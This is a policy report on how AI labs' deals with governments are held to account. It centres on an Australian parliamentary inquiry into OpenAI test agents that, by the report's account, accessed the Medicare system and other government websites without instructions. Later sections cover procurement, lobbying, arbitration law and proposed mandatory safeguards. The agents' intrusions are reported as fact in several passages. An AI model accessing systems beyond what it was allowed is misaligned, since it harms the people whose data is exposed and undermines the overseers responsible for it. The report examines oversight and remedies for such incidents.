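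A federal committee's powers may also be limited at home. Some lawyers argue that it can compel evidence only on subjects on which the federal parliament can make laws. They rely on a 1914 ruling about royal commissions, though the Parliament of Australia's *Powers of committees* expresses doubt about how far that ruling applies. This limit would probably matter little for AI companies, which federal law can regulate in many ways. A firmer limit protects ministers. Harry Evans, a former Clerk of the Senate, describes a well-established principle that neither House tries to compel the other's members.

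At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. It had also begun monitoring its models in real time during tests. Kwon said that when an agent hacked another system the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

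This was an improvement, and public pressure probably hastened it. But the committee had to take most of the evidence on trust. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian breaches, a claim no committee member could check. Altman's absence also reduced the political damage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* observes that he would have attracted much more coverage than Kwon.

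Ministers came under pressure too. In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of independent senator Fatima Payman. The messages revealed the government's own nine-day delay and showed that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach first.

### Why a memorandum needs no vote and no tender

A treaty is an agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, governed by international law. Australia normally tables its treaties in parliament, where a committee examines them before the government commits the country. A company cannot make a treaty, so a deal with a lab does not go through this examination, even if it is a binding contract worth billions. These deals usually include a sentence stating that they have no legal effect, which gives ministers another reason not to ask for a vote.

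That sentence matters more for procurement. Governments have to invite competing bids for purchases above a certain value, but a memorandum that commits no money is not a purchase. The Australian memorandum with Anthropic rules out favours in tenders, grant programmes and regulatory decisions. It also provides for the company to explore with the public service how to "support adoption of priority use cases". As in Chile, this early contact could give the lab an advantage in a later tender, even if nobody breaks a rule.

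Procurement law can reduce this advantage. In the EU, an authority that has consulted a company before a tender must share the relevant information with the other bidders. Losing bidders in Australia can take some complaints to the Federal Court. Neither rule helps if officials never hold a tender because a free trial turned into a small contract that then grew.

Ministers can reasonably argue that governments sign too many statements of intent for parliament to debate them all. A government can also leave a non-binding deal at any time. Australia could have dropped a non-binding partnership with OpenAI the day after it learned of the breach, whereas cancelling a five-year contract might have been expensive.

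### Documents, auditors, police and courts

Freedom of information laws let journalists and citizens request documents that a government hasn't published. Australian agencies keep a public log of what they release. One release by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) includes an announcement of OpenAI's memorandum with NEXTDC in the same words OpenAI had used on its website. Officials may refuse to release trade secrets, confidential material and anything that would harm national security, and a deal with a lab can involve all three. The government has published only the recommendations of its review into the Medicare breach and withheld the full report, apparently for security reasons.

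Auditors look at public bodies and public money. Before the breach, the Australian National Audit Office had examined how Services Australia handled cyber incidents and made ten recommendations, which the agency accepted. A similar audit could help explain why the agency itself didn't notice the intrusion. It wouldn't cover the testing in which the agent went wrong, because that took place inside an American company not working for the Australian government at the time.

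The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that it had not received "a formal report of crime" and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Even with a report, a prosecution would have been difficult. The main federal hacking offence requires that a person intended to access the data and knew the access was unauthorised. A company whose agent breaks in without instructions may have had neither that intention nor that knowledge. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, which has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, pointed out that a human who did the same would face prosecution, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

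Civil courts compensate for loss, and here there was little. Services Australia could perhaps claim the cost of repairs and investigation, but patients would struggle to show any damage. International law doesn't make the US government responsible unless it directed or controlled what the company did. If an American intelligence agency had opened the same files, Australia could have complained to Washington about a breach of its sovereignty. Albanese instead raised his "extreme concern" directly with Altman, as he might have with a foreign leader, but the law that applies between states didn't cover their dispute.

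### Boards and investors

A lab's directors could discipline its executives over a foreign deal that went wrong. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of American company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Both are incorporated in Delaware, where the law does not give those people, such as an Australian patient or an Emirati dissident, a claim based on that duty.

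Only shareholders who together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue to enforce this balance. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, that stake would be worth $19.3 billion. Once a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, a holding of $2 million is enough. A listing would make suing much easier, and would force a lab to disclose serious risks and important contracts. But investors would still sue mainly when they had something to gain. Those who want a share of the Gulf's business, or are themselves Gulf funds, have little reason to object to a deal there.

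### Bribery and lobbying laws

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids American companies to give foreign officials anything of value to win business. Executives have gone to prison for violating it, and companies have paid billions of dollars in penalties. President Trump paused new enforcement in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed it that June under narrower guidelines. Nobody has produced evidence of bribery in the labs' published deals, so the weaker enforcement may not have affected them.

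The act also permits much of what gives a lab influence. A lab can give free licences to a school system because they go to a public body rather than to an individual official. The act also does not stop a foreign state's fund from investing in an American lab, because the fund is paying the lab.

Another American law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register and disclose that work. A lab that urged Washington to send more chips to Abu Dhabi on the UAE's behalf might have to register. If it argued mainly for its own data centre, it could probably rely on an exemption for commercial activity. The act does not apply to an American company that lobbies ministers in Canberra or Santiago.

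That leaves the host country's own lobbying rules. Australia's federal register of lobbyists covers firms that lobby for clients but not a company's own employees, so OpenAI's staff can lobby without appearing on it. Chile's stricter rules have required officials since 2014 to publish their meetings with people who seek to influence decisions, including companies' own representatives. A journalist can therefore find out who met Chile's science minister before she signed OpenAI's memorandum, if the minister's office kept the register properly.

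### Former ministers and ambassadors

Britain's rules on the jobs former ministers take apply for two years after they leave office. George Osborne left the Treasury in 2016, more than nine years before he joined OpenAI, so the rules no longer covered him. They still covered Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister until July 2024 and became an adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. The committee that vetted such appointments told him not to lobby the British government for the company until two years after he left office. He said he would give his pay to charity.

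Those conditions were not legally binding, and they expired in July 2026. In the month Sunak's appointment became public, the government abolished the committee and gave its work to two other bodies. A former minister who seriously breaks the rules may now have to repay severance money, which is a modest penalty for someone with a well-paid job.

The greater gap is geographical, because national rules protect only a country's own government from its former ministers. A former British chancellor can negotiate with Canada or Chile for an American company, even though his contacts and his knowledge of how finance ministries work are just as useful there.

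Anthropic's witnesses in Sydney included Jeff Bleich, who was the American ambassador to Australia from 2009 to 2013. KBC gives his title as "special envoy", a term governments normally use. He told the committee that Anthropic had "never tried to dictate" Australia's copyright laws. American restrictions on former officials mostly concern their dealings with the US government, and Bleich had left the embassy more than a decade earlier. Australia asks its own former ministers to wait 18 months before lobbying on matters they handled in office.

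Work bans lasting decades would deter most people from becoming ministers, and a lab that employs someone who understands government may make fewer mistakes. None of these appointments is evidence that anyone misused inside knowledge. A public list of meetings, like Chile's, would deal with more of the problem than extending the ban by a year, because it would also cover lobbyists who have never held office.

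### What two oil cases decided

International courts settled long ago that a contract with a powerful company is not a treaty. After Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, Britain sued Iran at the International Court of Justice on behalf of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Iran had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for disputes about certain treaties, so Britain argued that the company's 1933 concession was also a treaty between the two governments, because they had settled an earlier dispute over it through the League of Nations.

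In July 1952 the judges rejected this by nine votes to five, with the British judge in the majority. They called the concession "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain had not signed it, so it had no rights under it. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI promises a host ten years of service, the promise doesn't bind the United States, which remains free to forbid the exports that the service needs.

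Companies did better in a case against Libya. Its government had nationalised the concessions of two American companies, Texaco Overseas Petroleum and California Asiatic, in 1973 and 1974. Their contracts provided for arbitration and applied Libyan law only where it agreed with international law. The contracts also barred Libya from changing the companies' rights without their consent. In 1977 the sole arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, held that these clauses had brought the contracts under international law and ordered Libya to honour them.

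In Dupuy's view, the companies had a limited capacity under international law that let them enforce only their contract rights and did not make them states. Libya took no part in the hearings but later settled by giving the companies oil worth $152 million. Another arbitrator had refused in 1973 to order Libya to restore BP's concession, so Dupuy's award is a weak guide to the remedy a company would get today.

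*Texaco* is the closest international law comes to recognising a lab as more than an ordinary business. Only a host government can grant that recognition, by signing a contract with such clauses. Nobody outside Stargate UAE knows whether its contracts contain them. If they do, the parties could arbitrate disputes over the project in private, and Emirati citizens would have no right to attend the hearings or even to learn of the case. An arbitrator could not enforce a memorandum like Chile's.

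### Complaints that nobody has to answer

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should look for the harm they might cause, prevent it and help put it right. The principles are not binding. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises contain similar standards, and governments that adopt them must set up an office to hear complaints. A 2023 revision extended the guidelines' advice to harm from technology.

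A trade union, a charity or an affected person can submit a complaint to an office called a National Contact Point, which decides whether the complaint deserves further attention and, if so, offers to mediate. If the company refuses or the talks fail, the office publishes a statement, which may include recommendations. The office can't order the company to attend, hand over documents or pay damages. The UAE hasn't adopted the guidelines, but the United States has, so someone could complain to the American office about OpenAI's conduct in Abu Dhabi. That office has traditionally offered mediation without ruling on who was right.

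In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British office that Gamma International had supplied surveillance software that Bahrain used against activists. Two years later the office criticised Gamma's lack of human-rights safeguards, but it got little help from the company and couldn't establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain. A complaint about a lab's models in a Gulf ministry would probably meet the same obstacle, since the evidence would be on the lab's and the ministry's computers.

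### Three deals and six questions

The table compares Anthropic's memorandum with Australia, OpenAI's with Britain, and the agreements behind Stargate UAE. For each question, a deal gets one point if the answer helps an outsider hold the parties to account, half a point if it helps a little, and none if it doesn't.

| Question | Anthropic and Australia | OpenAI and Britain | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
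| Is the text public? | Yes (1) | Yes (1) | Only announcements (0) |
| Is it binding? | No (0) | No (0) | The contracts probably are (1) |
| Who approved it? | The industry minister, without a vote (½) | The technology department, without a vote (½) | The companies, within a framework from two governments (½) |
| Who audits it? | Nobody in particular, though the national auditor can examine the department (½) | The same (½) | American officials can check chips and security (½) |
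| Who can sue? | Nobody (0) | Nobody (0) | Probably the companies that signed (½) |
| How can it end? | Either side can stop (1) | Either side can stop (1) | Terms unpublished, though Washington could withhold licences (0) |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2½ |

The totals are close, but the deals score points on different criteria. The Australian and British memoranda are public but unenforceable. The companies that signed the Emirati contracts can probably enforce them, but the public can't read them. Weighting the criteria equally is also a subjective choice. Someone who cared mostly about legal remedies would rank Stargate UAE first, at least for the companies involved.

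However, deals that are easy to leave don't always help the public. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its voluntary memorandum with the UK government gave ministers no right to demand an explanation.

### Proposed remedies and their critics

On 10 November Albanese announced that AI companies would have to follow mandatory safeguards to operate in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models at every stage, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt when the rules change. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would do the technical work. The government plans to put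 the law to parliament in 2027 but has not yet decided which companies and models it will cover.

Quick reporting has the widest support. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would welcome a legal duty because its staff had been making up a standard as they went along. Australia already requires firms to disclose some intrusions within 72 hours. If the same deadline had applied from 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But most of the delay came from the time it took to discover the breach, which a reporting deadline can't shorten. The duty to keep models secure during development might do more if the regulator interprets it as requiring firms to monitor agents during testing.

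Companies fear that a report will become evidence against them. The government's review therefore suggested some protection for those who report incidents and near misses, though Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement didn't address how officials may use the information. Full immunity would go too far, because a lab could escape any penalty by reporting what it did. A narrower rule could forbid the use of a report as evidence if it was made promptly, but leave the regulator free to investigate the incident itself.

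The review also proposed making a company guilty of a crime if its AI model caused harm that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia introduced a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024. The AI offence would avoid the question of what an agent intended, which makes the hacking law so hard to apply. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants to stop anyone from pleading that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But nobody yet agrees on what reasonable steps are for a frontier lab. Until the regulator publishes standards, courts would have to guess, and a cautious company might keep its best models out of Australia.

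Independent tests require qualified people, and Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where those people were in the government's plan. The labs can pay them far more than a public institute can. A test also covers only the model the lab hands over, and the agent that broke into Medicare was unreleased.

A government could require every large lab to appoint a local representative who accepts legal papers, keeps certain records in the country and must answer a committee's summons, though this would not bring Altman himself to Sydney. The EU already requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to name a representative there. Companies may object to the cost, but it would be tiny compared with that of a data centre. Parliament could also insist on seeing any agreement with a lab that involves sensitive public data, defence or a large share of the electricity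 supply, with prices removed where necessary. Ministers would lose some speed and secrecy, but they could still sign ordinary agreements about training or research without asking anyone.

The most serious objection to national rules is that Washington may retaliate. Australia has already angered the Trump administration with its social media ban for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news, TimesLIVE reports. Henry Fraser of Queensland University of Technology thinks the Australian government either doesn't expect a backlash or has decided that voters' worries matter more. Mandatory reporting is harder to attack as hostile to American companies because OpenAI supports it. Rules on copyright or energy are more likely to cause a dispute because the labs oppose some of them.

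Australia has leverage that doesn't depend on new laws. When the breach became public, large data centres linked to OpenAI and Anthropic were still waiting for government clearance. As far as planning law allows, officials could require incident reporting and access for inspectors as conditions of approval, which are far easier to enforce than a memorandum. But the government also wants labs to train models in Australia, partly because it believes this would give it more "access and influence". If it asks for too much, the labs can build elsewhere, and the government would have less of both.
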